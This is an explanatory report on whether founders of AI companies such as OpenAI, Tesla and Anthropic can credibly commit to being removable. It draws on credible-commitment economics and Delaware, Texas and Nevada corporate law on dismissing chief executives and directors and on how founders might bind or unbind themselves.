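# Can founders of AI companies credibly commit to remaining removable?

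## What it means to be removable, and what makes a promise credible

A founder is removable if some other person or body can dismiss them and the dismissal holds. In most companies this matters mainly to investors, but in artificial intelligence it has become a public question because the people who run the leading companies say they are building a very powerful and dangerous technology. Some of them have offered their own removability as a reason to trust them with it. How credible that assurance is depends on company law, who holds the votes, and what the founder could do to resist dismissal.

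### What the founders have said

The best-known statement came from Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, at Bloomberg's technology summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023. Robison (2023) reported on his appearance the same day and noted that he held no equity in the company. Altman said that the world shouldn't trust him, that "no one person should be trusted here", and that he had no super voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. He then said, in Fast Company Middle East's wording, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine also quoted him as saying that the board should in time become democratic enough to include all of humanity. The board fired him five months later, but he returned within days. At Davos in January 2024, he recalled his earlier remark and said, "The board did that" (Fortune, 2024).

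On 15 January 2024 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, posted that he was uncomfortable making the carmaker a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, a share he described as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". On an earnings call later that month, quoted by Electrek, he said that with 25% he could not control the company "even if I go bonkers", and that the others could "throw me out". He also said on the call that two classes of stock would have been ideal, and that he did not want more money, only to be "an effective steward of very powerful technology", as Teslarati reported. By July 2025 he held 13%. According to Fortune (2025), he then said that he did not want to be "easily ousted by activist shareholders", investors who buy stakes to force changes, but that the board should still be able to fire him if he went "crazy".

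Musk could now reach nearly 29% of the votes if he meets every target in a new pay plan. Ewing (2025) explained this in *Control of Tesla Is at Stake* before shareholders approved the plan. The increase from 25% to 29% matters because many shareholders never vote. If 60% of the other shares take part, a holder of 25% casts 36% of the votes, and opponents need 78% of the remaining votes to win a simple majority. Against a holder of 29%, they need 84%.

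Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, came to the subject through a more general worry about concentrated power. In November 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was uncomfortable with decisions about AI being made "by a few companies, by a few people" (Rogelberg, 2025). In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. A month later he said on a podcast that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026).

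Dario Amodei discussed his own removal in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview Bloomberg released on 17 June 2026. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* paraphrased him as saying that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board, and through that power can remove him. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a shorter film from the same conversations, Amodei acknowledged that for someone who knows nothing about him or the company, starting from distrust "is pretty rational".

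Altman and Amodei each described a power that another body held at the time, and Musk described the share of votes he wanted. As reported, none of them promised to accept dismissal or to leave the rules unchanged afterwards, so it makes more sense to study the arrangements than the remarks.

### Who does what in a company

A company's shareholders ordinarily elect its directors. The directors form the board, which oversees the company and appoints the chief executive and other officers, who run it from day to day. The charter, which the founders file with a state government, is the company's highest internal rulebook and sets, among other things, how many votes each kind of share carries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with this standard structure to show how far they have departed from it. Because a trust,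 a nonprofit or a public authority may do the job that shareholders and boards do elsewhere, this report uses "overseer" for any person or body meant to be able to dismiss a founder.

A founder often holds three positions at once, and can lose each without the others:

- The job of chief executive, which the board can take away.
- The seat on the board, which depends on whoever elects and removes directors.
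- Voting control, which an overseer can rarely take away at all. It usually ends because the founder sells shares, because the company issues new ones to other people, or because a charter term says so.

Voting control matters most, because it can undo the other two losses. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes, and a board of seven dismisses her as chief executive by four to three. At the next election of directors, she can replace the four who voted against her, and the new board can rehire her. A founder with 5% of the votes could not do this. At Anthropic, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' 50.1% of the general shareholder vote decides the other three seats.

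### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others can rely on it because breaking it later would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. Good character isn't part of the definition. The idea owes much to Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often gain by giving up options. One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because lenders would have no way to enforce repayment. Similarly, a founder whom nobody can dismiss may sincerely promise to step down and still be unable to give anyone a reason to rely on that promise.

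Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed why this problem arises even when the person making the promise means well. In their example, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People expect the government to protect any houses built there anyway, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. The policy was best when the government announced it, because it might have deterred people from building. Once the houses exist, it can no longer deter anyone, and keeping to it only does harm. A founder's pledge has the same problem. It is most useful early, when she needs staff, capital and public tolerance. By the time somebody asks her to go, she already has all three, and she may sincerely believe that the company would be worse off without her.

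A founder also resembles a king in that she often writes the rules meant to bind her. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied how English monarchs escaped this problem. The Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who stood in their way. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and judges gained protection from royal dismissal. Parliament had also just helped to drive out a king, which made the threat of doing so again believable. Lenders responded, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Economic historians including Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh have disputed how much of this the new institutions explain, because the interest the government paid stayed high for decades. The case is still instructive because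 the king became a better borrower when other people gained the power to stop him.

Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) looks at promises in private deals. In it, a supplier hesitates to build a specialised plant for a buyer who might cancel, so the buyer reassures the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something of value that the buyer loses by cancelling. For a founder, the obvious hostage is stock. Williamson warned that whoever holds a hostage and would like to keep it has a motive to invent a breach. If investors both judged whether the founder had broken her word and received the forfeited shares, she would be foolish to sign, so a charity would be a better recipient.

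### A worked example

Suppose a founder has promised to leave whenever the overseer asks, and years later the overseer does. Staying in office is worth $100 million to her, counting pay, influence and her interest in the work, and leaving is worth $20 million. If nothing enforces the promise, she gains $80 million by refusing, so she refuses. She would leave if refusing automatically cost her more than $80 million, whether or not she kept the job.

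Penalties are seldom automatic. More often the overseer has to fight, in court or in a shareholder vote, and wins with some probability *p*. If the founder wins, she keeps her $100 million. If she loses, she is out anyway and also bears a further loss *L*: forfeited shares, legal bills, a damaged name. Refusing is then worth (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × (20 − *L*), against 20 for leaving quietly. The promise holds when

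*L* > 80 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Chance that the overseer wins | Further loss needed to make the founder leave |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than $320 million |
| 50% | more than $80 million |
| 80% | more than $20 million |
| 90% | more than about $9 million |
| 100% | none |

The penalty needed to deter a founder from fighting removal is thus small when the overseer is strong and enormous when the overseer is weak. Even an overseer who wins nine times in ten will face a fight if the founder has nothing to lose by fighting.

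A fixed forfeit becomes a weaker deterrent as the company grows. If the company becomes ten times as valuable, the gain from a successful refusal rises to $800 million. A forfeit of a little over $80 million, which was enough when the overseer had an even chance of winning, now works only if the overseer wins about 91% of the time. A forfeit set as a percentage of the founder's shares would at least grow with the company.

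Financial incentives may also be ineffective. Angelo reports that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so losing stock might trouble them less than it would most people, or more if they care a great deal about what the gifts would do. A founder who is convinced that only she can bring a dangerous technology safely into the world may value her office above any sum that could be written into a contract, in which case almost everything depends on *p*.

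### Four questions

The example takes for granted that the overseer asks, and that *p* stays where it was when the founder made her promise. In practice neither is safe to assume. Any arrangement for removing a founder therefore has to pass four tests:

1. Legal power: can an overseer remove the founder under the rules as they stand?
2. Willingness: would the overseer use that power? Stokel-Walker draws this distinction for AI companies, between a legal right to intervene and actually intervening.
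3. Lasting effect: would the removal hold, or would staff, investors or the founder's own votes reverse it?
4. Permanence: can the founder change the rules before the day comes?

The promise fails if the arrangement fails any one test, so small doubts add up. If an arrangement has a 90% chance of passing each of the four tests, given that it has passed the earlier ones, the promise holds only about 66% of the time. Altman's June 2023 remark was accurate about the board's legal power, and the board proved willing to remove him, but his dismissal did not last.

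### Removable by whom?

An overseer who can dismiss a founder for recklessness can usually dismiss her for caution too. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this pressure "amoral drift", the term from which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title. Suppose that a bidder offers to buy a listed company and raise its profits by dropping an ethical commitment that reduces them. Each small shareholder knows that his shares will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells, even if he would prefer the company to stay as it was. The directors can foresee this, so they drop the commitment themselves to keep control, before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen even without the threat of a bid. Hart and Zingales' remedies include special charter terms, shares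 with unequal votes and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders.

Founders make the same case for themselves. In June 2023 Altman ruled out an early stock-market listing because OpenAI, once it had built superintelligence, would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). Musk's fear of activist shareholders and Anthropic's explanation for its founders' 50.1% vote are versions of the same argument. According to Reuters reporters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic called its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing for its stock-market listing.

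The worry about investors is reasonable. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it could not, partly because even the directors the trust selects owe duties to stockholders.

It is less clear that the worry justifies protecting a chief executive from dismissal. Job protection has a respectable precedent in government. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms and the president may dismiss them only for cause, which makes it harder for a president to engineer an economic boom before an election. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) applies that model to AI companies, but proposes protecting internal safety teams so that they can stand up to the chief executive.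 Protecting the chief executive would equally protect one who has stopped caring about safety. It may not keep the profit motive out either. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter contends that at OpenAI and Anthropic the stronger pressure comes from employees and big technology partners with a stake in future profits, and weakening the shareholders leaves that pressure in place.

A founder can, however, be protected from removal by one overseer but still removable by another. Anthropic roughly follows this design, since its founders can outvote investors but a trust with no shares it could profit from picks most of the board. How well this works depends on the remaining overseer, and Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees.

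## How corporate law lets directors and chief executives be removed

An overseer's legal power over a founder depends first on which state's law governs the company. For most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that state is Delaware. A Delaware board can remove a founder as chief executive in a single meeting, but generally only shareholders can remove her as a director.

### Dismissing the chief executive

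Delaware's corporation statute covers directors in *§ 141. Board of directors* and officers, including the chief executive, in section 142. Section 142 leaves the length of an officer's term to the board or to the bylaws, a rulebook that ranks below the charter. Bylaws usually let the board dismiss a chief executive at any time without giving a reason. If she is dismissed two years into a five-year contract, she can sue for lost pay, but a court won't order the company to keep her. Shareholders can't dismiss a chief executive directly, so if the board supports her, they have to change the board first.

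A board can dismiss even a founder who holds most of the votes. Eldon Klaassen started Allegro Development, a Dallas company, in 1984 and still held a majority of the votes in November 2012, when the board dismissed him over poor financial results. The directors voted at a regular meeting and did not warn him of the vote beforehand. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that they were entitled to dismiss him this way, as Posgate (2014) reported in *Baker Botts Prevails in Critical Delaware Supreme Court Case*.

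Klaassen asked the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to declare that he was still chief executive. He also claimed to have removed two directors and filled three seats by signing a document as majority shareholder. The chief executive's job mattered because, under Allegro's governing documents, whoever held it could remove directors and appoint new ones (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, 2013). In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, Judge J. Travis Laster (2013) ruled that Klaassen could no longer challenge his dismissal. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2014, finding that he had acquiesced in it (Potter Anderson, *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*).

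He had sued under section 225, one of the Delaware Code's rules on meetings and elections, which begin with *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*. Any shareholder or director, or an officer whose title is disputed, can use it to have the court decide who holds an office. Without a procedure like this, two people could each claim to run a company, and its staff and banks wouldn't know whose orders to follow.

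### Removing a director

Directors can't vote a colleague off the board. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that this power belongs to the shareholders. The Court of Chancery has blocked at least one way around the rule. In Kurz v. Holbrook (2010), it struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. Directors can still take away a colleague's other titles. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit, however, and a Delaware nonprofit without shareholders can set different rules.

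The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, but only if a court has already convicted her of a felony connected with her duties or found that she was disloyal to the company. The Chancery court must then find that she acted in bad faith and that the company would suffer irreparable harm if she stayed.

Shareholders have much more freedom. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The majority is counted out of all the votes shareholders could cast, including those of people who don't vote, so if holders of 70% of the votes take part, removal needs more than 71% of the votes cast. At an ordinary election, the candidates with the most votes win unless the company has chosen another rule, so it can be easier to defeat a director at the next election than to remove her before it.

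But if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. A single share can carry this power, which is how Anthropic's trust can dismiss directors although it owns almost none of the company. The rule can also protect a founder who owns the class that elects her, since the other shareholders can't remove her without cause even if they hold 90% of the remaining votes.

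Cumulative voting also protects minority shareholders. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its holder can give all of them to one candidate. Suppose a company has 100 shares and seven seats, and a founder owns 13 shares. She has 91 votes to give herself. The other holders have 609 votes, or 87 for each of seven candidates, so they can't keep her off the board. Section 141(k) extends this protection to removal. Unless the other holders remove the entire board, they can't remove her without cause if her votes would be enough to elect her. If they do remove the entire board, she can win a seat again at the next election.

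The staggered board, where only some seats come up for election each year, is the most important exception for large companies. Shareholders can remove directors on such a board early only for cause, unless the charter also allows removal without it. The statute doesn't define cause. In Campbell v. Loew's (1957), a fight over MGM's parent company, the Court of Chancery held that a director's wish to take over the management wasn't cause, but that a planned campaign of harassment against the company could be. It also held that accused directors must hear the charges and have a chance to answer them before the vote. Under the court's reading of cause, a founder who honestly believes that a risky product release is right probably hasn't given shareholders cause to remove her, even if most outside experts think she is wrong.

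### Charter and bylaw terms that make removal harder

Some companies without a staggered board have tried to keep the protection it gives directors. VAALCO Energy, a Houston oil company, gave up its staggered board in 2010 under pressure from investors, but its charter still allowed directors to be removed only for cause. After the company's shares lost nearly 80% of their value in the year to September 2015, investors with about 11% of the stock tried to remove four of the seven directors. The company replied that they had shown no cause. Laster, who had also decided Klaassen's case, struck down the for-cause requirement that December. He held that under section 141(k) a charter can't require cause for removal unless the company has a staggered board or cumulative voting.

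About 175 other listed companies had similar terms (Reder and Meyers, 2016, *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly-Used Corporate Classified Board Provision*). Many had probably copied the wording from one another. VAALCO settled two days after the ruling. Two directors resigned, and the investors chose one replacement and agreed on the other with the board. The investors had won the right to seek all four seats but accepted much less, perhaps because they still had to persuade holders of another 39% of the shares.

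Nutrisystem, which sells diet plans, had a term like VAALCO's and dropped it in January 2016, but it kept a bylaw requiring two-thirds of all the votes to remove a director. A shareholder sued, and in Frechter v. Zier (2017) the Court of Chancery struck down the bylaw. The company argued that the statute left room for a stricter rule because it provides that a majority "may" remove directors. The court replied that a two-thirds requirement would prevent a simple majority from using a power the statute gives it.

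The ruling leaves founders an alternative. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017) point out in *Frechter v. Zier* that another part of the statute lets a charter, though not a bylaw, raise the share of votes needed for a decision. A founder who thinks of this early can put a two-thirds rule in the charter, and then anyone with a little over a third of the votes can block a removal. Voting rules in bylaws can also be easier to repeal than they appear. In Frankino v. Gleason (1999), a shareholder with 55% of the votes wanted to enlarge the board, but the bylaws required 80% to change the article on its size. The 80% rule was in a different article, which could be changed without an 80% vote. He used his 55% to repeal the rule, enlarged the board and filled the new seats, and the court upheld his actions.

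### How quickly shareholders can act

A majority with the right to remove directors still needs an opportunity to use it. Companies hold an annual meeting to elect directors, and if more than 13 months pass without one, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one. Between annual meetings, only the board can call a special meeting, unless the charter or bylaws let others do so. Shareholders must get 10 to 60 days' notice of a meeting.

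Written consent is faster than a meeting. Under section 228, shareholders can do anything by signing a document that they could do at a meeting, without prior notice or debate. They need as many votes as they would at a meeting where every share voted, and they have 60 days to collect the signatures after delivering the first one to the company. A founder with a majority can act with a single signature, while small holders still have to campaign for enough support. A charter can rule out written consent, which makes it harder for investors to surprise a founder and for a founder to retaliate against the board.

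Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, section 223 lets the remaining directors fill the empty seats, even if too few remain for an ordinary meeting. An overseer who removes three of seven directors may therefore see the other four appoint three people much like those removed. If a class of shares elected the missing director, the other directors elected by that class choose the replacement. If fewer than half the seats still have directors, holders of 10% of the votes can ask the court to order an election.

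### A board of seven

Suppose a founder is chief executive and one of seven directors. Unless the company's rules require more, four directors make a quorum, the minimum for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides.

| Directors present | Votes needed to dismiss her as chief executive |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 or fewer | no valid vote |

Section 141 doesn't bar the founder from voting on her own dismissal, so when all seven directors attend, dismissing her takes four votes from the other six. The remaining directors can't block those four by staying away, because four directors are a quorum. Three opponents can dismiss her only if two or three of the other directors miss the meeting. Either way, her opponents need a meeting, because every director must sign for the board to act by written consent, and the founder won't sign her own dismissal.

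A charter may give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of the directors may not have a majority of the votes. If the founder has three votes and her six colleagues have one each, dismissing her at a full meeting takes five of the six. If she has seven votes, she can outvote all of them together.

Replacing the board can take longer than dismissing the chief executive. If all seven seats come up for election every year, shareholders can replace the whole board in one election. On a staggered board, the seats might come up in groups of two, two and three. A majority is four seats, so electing a new one takes two elections, and Reder and Meyers note that a company can leave up to 13 months between them. Because of this delay, lawyers regard a staggered board as the strongest defence against a hostile takeover.

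Staggering protects whoever sits on the board, and those people may be the founder's opponents. Suppose the board votes four to three to dismiss the earlier founder, who holds 60% of the votes. If the board isn't staggered and the charter allows written consent, she can remove the four directors, elect replacements and get her job back within days, perhaps the same day. If the board is staggered, she can't remove them without cause and may have to wait for two annual elections, which gives a new chief executive time to settle in. If the bylaws set the number of directors, though, she can use her votes to enlarge the board from seven to fifteen and elect eight allies. The charter can prevent this by fixing the number itself.

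After her dismissal she also remains a director, with one vote in seven on her successor and every other board decision. She can inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to her role, and if the company objects, it has to prove her purpose is improper. She can go to court over a late annual meeting or a disputed appointment. By refusing to sign written consents, she can force the board to meet whenever it wants to act. The other directors can get around some of this by giving sensitive work to a committee without her, although a committee can't change the bylaws.

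When a company appoints a founder as chief executive, it could ask her to sign a resignation from the board that takes effect if she stops holding that position. The Delaware Code allows resignations that depend on a future event, but it expressly allows irrevocable ones only for directors who fail to receive a specified vote for re-election. A founder might therefore be able to withdraw her resignation before it takes effect.

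### When a board interferes with the vote

Directors who expect to lose a vote have often tried to change its terms. In the classic case, the mining company Atlas had a staggered board of seven, and its charter allowed up to fifteen directors. In December 1987, Blasius Industries, which owned 9.1% of Atlas, asked the other shareholders to sign written consents that would create eight new seats and fill them with Blasius's candidates. The next day the Atlas board held an emergency meeting by telephone and added two directors of its own choosing. That left six seats for Blasius to fill, too few for a majority.

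Allen (1988), in *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, cancelled the Atlas board's appointment of two new directors because its main purpose was to stop shareholders from electing a new majority. Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery, accepted that the board had acted in good faith. Blasius wanted Atlas to borrow heavily and pay the money out to shareholders, and Atlas's bankers thought this could end in bankruptcy. The ruling did not change the outcome, because Blasius had fallen short in an extremely close count of shareholder consents.

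Later boards tried other methods. At the packaging company Shorewood, where management controlled 24% of the stock, the board responded to a takeover bid by requiring two-thirds of all votes to change the bylaws, and later lowered this to 60%. Even at 60%, a challenger needed the votes of 79% of the shares that management didn't control, and any share not voted effectively counted against the change. The Court of Chancery struck the rule down in Chesapeake v. Shore (2000). In Pell v. Kill (2016), the same court blocked a staggered board of eight from cutting the seats up for election from three to one so that its members would keep a majority.

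The current test comes from a dispute over UIP, a property services company. Marion Coster inherited half of it from her husband, one of its founders. She and the other owner, Steven Schwat, couldn't agree on directors, so she asked the court to appoint a custodian with full authority over the company. The board, made up of Schwat and two executives, responded by selling a one-third stake for $41,289.67 to one of those executives, to whom it had long promised shares. The sale cut Coster's stake from a half to a third, so she could no longer block decisions alone.

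In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (Seitz, 2023), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale and set out two steps for such cases, with the burden of proof on the board. The directors must first show that they faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that their motives weren't selfish. They must then show that their response was reasonable, went no further than the threat required, and neither deprived shareholders of a vote nor coerced them. UIP's board passed because many of the company's key contracts could have ended if a custodian took over. Youngwood, Waldman and Blake (2023), in *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights*, likewise stress the findings that the board had compelling reasons and no inequitable purpose. The trial court had called the circumstances "exceptionally unique", so other boards can't count on the same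 result.

A board that has dismissed a controlling founder and fears her return could try to issue enough new shares to end her majority. In a footnote, Seitz quotes a later ruling in Klaassen's dispute that a loyal board may "oppose, constrain, or even dilute" a controlling shareholder. But directors can't justify dilution by claiming to know better than shareholders do who should run the company, and a board that simply distrusted her judgment about AI would be making roughly that claim. The board would need evidence of a specific danger to the company, and the founder would sue immediately.

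### Texas and Nevada

Some companies have left Delaware, including Tesla, which moved to Texas in 2024. Texas law is similar on the main points. Shareholders can normally remove directors with or without cause, but on a staggered board they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. The Texas statute expressly allows a board to dismiss an officer without cause, though the officer keeps any rights under her contract. Written consent is harder to use than in Delaware, because every shareholder has to sign unless the charter allows fewer signatures.

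Nevada law protects a founder from removal more than Delaware law does. Removing a director in Nevada takes two-thirds of all the votes, with or without cause, so a founder with 34% can block her own removal even after serious misconduct. In Delaware she would need half the votes to do the same, unless the charter contained further protections. Her 34% doesn't guarantee that she keeps her seat at the next Nevada election, though, because by default the candidates with the most votes win.

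## How a founder can be legally bound, and how the bond can be undone

A founder can later change many of the ordinary rules for removing her. If she wants people to believe that she will stay removable, she has to give up votes, property, or the freedom to rewrite part of the charter. Delaware law lets her give up all three, but it also leaves her several ways to get them back, most of which require only her own votes and a board that agrees with her.

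### What a founder can sign

The simplest device is a voting agreement. Section 218 of the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* lets two or more shareholders agree in a signed document on how they will vote, or on a procedure for deciding. A founder with 60% of the votes could sign one with a charity that owns one share, promising to vote herself off the board if the charity asks and not to vote out directors for dismissing her. If she breaks her word, the charity can sue her. But the parties can cancel the agreement whenever they all want to, so it is worth little if the other party is a co-founder or early investor who wants her to stay. She could also sell shares to a friend who never signed, unless the agreement forbids it.

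A voting trust goes further, because the founder transfers her shares to a trustee, who votes them for the term of the agreement. She can set one up alone, and she usually keeps the dividends. The company must hold a copy of the agreement, which any shareholder can inspect. The main advantage over a voting agreement is that the founder no longer has the votes, so in a dispute she has to sue the trustee, whereas the charity in the first example has to sue her. If several trustees disagree, the majority decides. If they split evenly, the votes are divided equally, so two trustees holding her 60% could cast 30% each way. H2O, a library of open legal casebooks, describes voting trusts as more complicated than voting agreements and rarely used. Like a voting agreement, a voting trust is weak if the other party is sympathetic to the founder, because she and the trustee can amend it in writing.

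With an irrevocable proxy, the founder keeps her shares but gives someone else the power to vote them. She can normally withdraw a proxy at any time, and it lapses after three years unless it sets a longer period. Under Section 212, a proxy is irrevocable only if the document states that it is, and only while the holder has "an interest sufficient in law" in either the shares or the company. A bank that has taken the shares as security for a loan has such an interest. An independent overseer, such as a charity with no money in the company, may not, so the founder might be able to revoke its proxy. In Haft v. Haft (1995), the Court of Chancery decided that a chief executive's interest in keeping his office was enough to support an irrevocable proxy over shares he had sold to his son. A founder may therefore find it easier to get irrevocable proxies from her supporters than to give one to an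 independent overseer.

A founder can also sign an irrevocable resignation from the board that takes effect if she fails to win "a specified vote for reelection". The statute doesn't define that vote, so she could probably specify a majority of the votes she doesn't own. Suppose she has 60%, and the other shareholders cast 10% for her and 30% against. She would win an ordinary election with 70%, but the resignation would take effect because she won only a quarter of the other votes. Any shareholder could then ask the court to declare the seat vacant. The resignation wouldn't affect her job as chief executive. If the board is staggered, the vote might come only once every three years. The remaining directors could also reappoint her unless the company's rules prevent it.

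A founder can agree to forfeit property if she refuses to leave. For example, a contract might give a named charity 10% of her shares if she hasn't left within 30 days of a valid request. In Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors, without reviewing whether the condition was reasonable. But those partners lost future payments because they competed. A court might treat a founder's loss of shares she already owns, for refusing to leave, as a penalty, which contract law generally doesn't enforce. The charity would be safer if the shares were already held by an escrow agent, a neutral party who keeps property until a condition occurs. If the shares would go to the company instead, a friendly board can waive the forfeiture. Even if a charity receives them, the board could compensate the founder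 with new shares unless the contract rules that out.

The most durable device is a charter term that only a separate class of shares can change. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a company to create a class, even one consisting of a single share, with whatever voting powers its charter sets out. If an overseer holds that share and can use it to elect certain directors, section 242 (*Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*) requires the overseer's consent to any charter amendment that would adversely change the share's "powers, preferences, or special rights". Section 242 also prevents shareholders from repealing a charter's 80% voting requirement with less than an 80% vote, so the manoeuvre that defeated the 80% bylaw in Frankino v. Gleason wouldn't work against a charter term.

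The class vote covers only rights that belong to the class. In 2022, Fox Corporation asked its voting shareholders to protect officers from some lawsuits. Holders of its other shares, which ordinarily carry no vote, argued that they were losing the right to sue and should have had a separate vote. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the right to sue was not a special right of their class. An overseer would therefore be safer if the charter let it elect a majority of the board, whatever the board's size. If the charter instead let it elect four of seven directors and the company enlarged the board to fifteen, the overseer would lose its majority but still elect four, and it might fail to persuade a court that its right had changed.

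### The ways out

A founder's most direct way to undo a removal clause is to amend the charter. The board must first adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable. Holders of a majority of all the votes must then approve it, along with a majority of any class entitled to its own vote. A founder with 60% of the votes can't start an amendment without the board, but she can usually replace a board that refuses. Unless a separate class vote protects the removal clause, it therefore lasts only as long as the board opposes her. Where written consent is available, she and the directors could complete the amendment in a single day.

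Even a class vote on charter amendments may not protect the overseer's rights if the company merges. The company can merge with an empty shell that it owns, and the surviving company's charter can leave those rights out. A similar question arose in 1989, when Warner was about to merge with a subsidiary of Time. Warner's charter gave holders of one series of preferred stock a vote on changes that would hurt them, and they wanted a separate vote on the merger. In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, Allen ruled that they weren't entitled to one because any harm would come from the merger, not from a charter amendment. He read the words "amend, alter or repeal" as referring to amendments made under section 242. Go Syfert's *Warner Commun. v. Chris-craft Indus* lists later decisions that rely on this reading.

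Lawyers learned to word charters to avoid this problem. In 1998 Avatex planned to merge into a shell company, Xetava. Avatex's preferred shareholders would have exchanged their stock for about 73% of Xetava's ordinary shares and lost their special rights. According to the opinion in Elliott v. Avatex, available on Justia, Avatex's charter gave them a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Delaware's Supreme Court held that this wording entitled them to a separate vote on the merger. A removal clause without similar wording could be eliminated through a merger, the route that Warner used.

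Issuing new shares can weaken an overseer without changing its rights. Suppose a founder has 40 million votes, the overseer has 30 million, and everyone else has 30 million. If the company sells 50 million new one-vote shares to an investor who supports the founder, the overseer's share of the votes falls from 30% to 20%, and the founder and the investor together hold 60%. The board may not need anyone else's approval if the charter has already authorised enough shares. Some charters even let the board decide the voting power of a new class. A court could still apply the Coster test if the board's purpose was to influence a vote, but a company that needs money for data centres can usually give that as its reason for the sale.

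Listed companies can also increase the number of authorised shares more easily than they can make most other charter changes. They need only more votes for than against, so if holders of 60% of the votes take part, just over 30% can approve the increase. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes a clarification, effective on 1 August 2026, about existing charters that let shareholders as a whole authorise new shares without a separate class vote. This common wording doesn't preserve the old majority requirement unless the charter expressly says so or sets a stricter one. An overseer whose power depends on its percentage stake therefore needs a veto over new shares. A right to elect particular directors can't be diluted in the same way, because it doesn't depend on how many other shares exist.

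The company can also leave Delaware. Converting into a company of another state ordinarily takes a board resolution and a majority of all the votes, and the company adopts a new charter when it converts. Moving to Nevada, for example, would protect a founder on the board, because removing a director there takes a two-thirds vote.

The travel company TripAdvisor and its parent planned to reincorporate from Delaware to Nevada, and the plan could not have passed without the controlling shareholder's votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Other shareholders objected that the move would reduce the legal liability of the people in charge. The Court of Chancery applied "entire fairness", a demanding test that requires defendants to justify both the process and the result. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling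 in Maffei v. Palkon on 4 February 2025. It applied the business judgment rule, under which judges rarely second-guess directors, according to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *Delaware Supreme Court Overturns Tripadvisor Decision, Providing a Clearer Path for Reincorporation*.

Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule* notes that the court left room for stricter review if a company moves to escape pending or threatened litigation. The best time for a founder to move her company out of Delaware is therefore before anyone has tried to remove her, when she can present the move as a matter of cost or legal predictability and the threat to the overseer is still hypothetical.

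A company can drop its public benefit status too. When Delaware created this type of company in 2013, it required approval from 90% of each class of shares for an ordinary company to adopt the status, and two-thirds to give it up. The legislature later removed both thresholds, and an ordinary charter amendment is now enough unless the charter requires more. A founder with a majority and a friendly board can therefore remove the stated purpose, although the company might lose staff or customers who cared about it.

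### How much a board can promise

A founder can sign away her own votes, but dismissing a chief executive is the board's job. An overseer might therefore want the company to promise that its board will act when asked. Delaware's courts and legislature have argued for several years about whether a company can make such a promise, mostly in cases where founders wanted protection from their boards.

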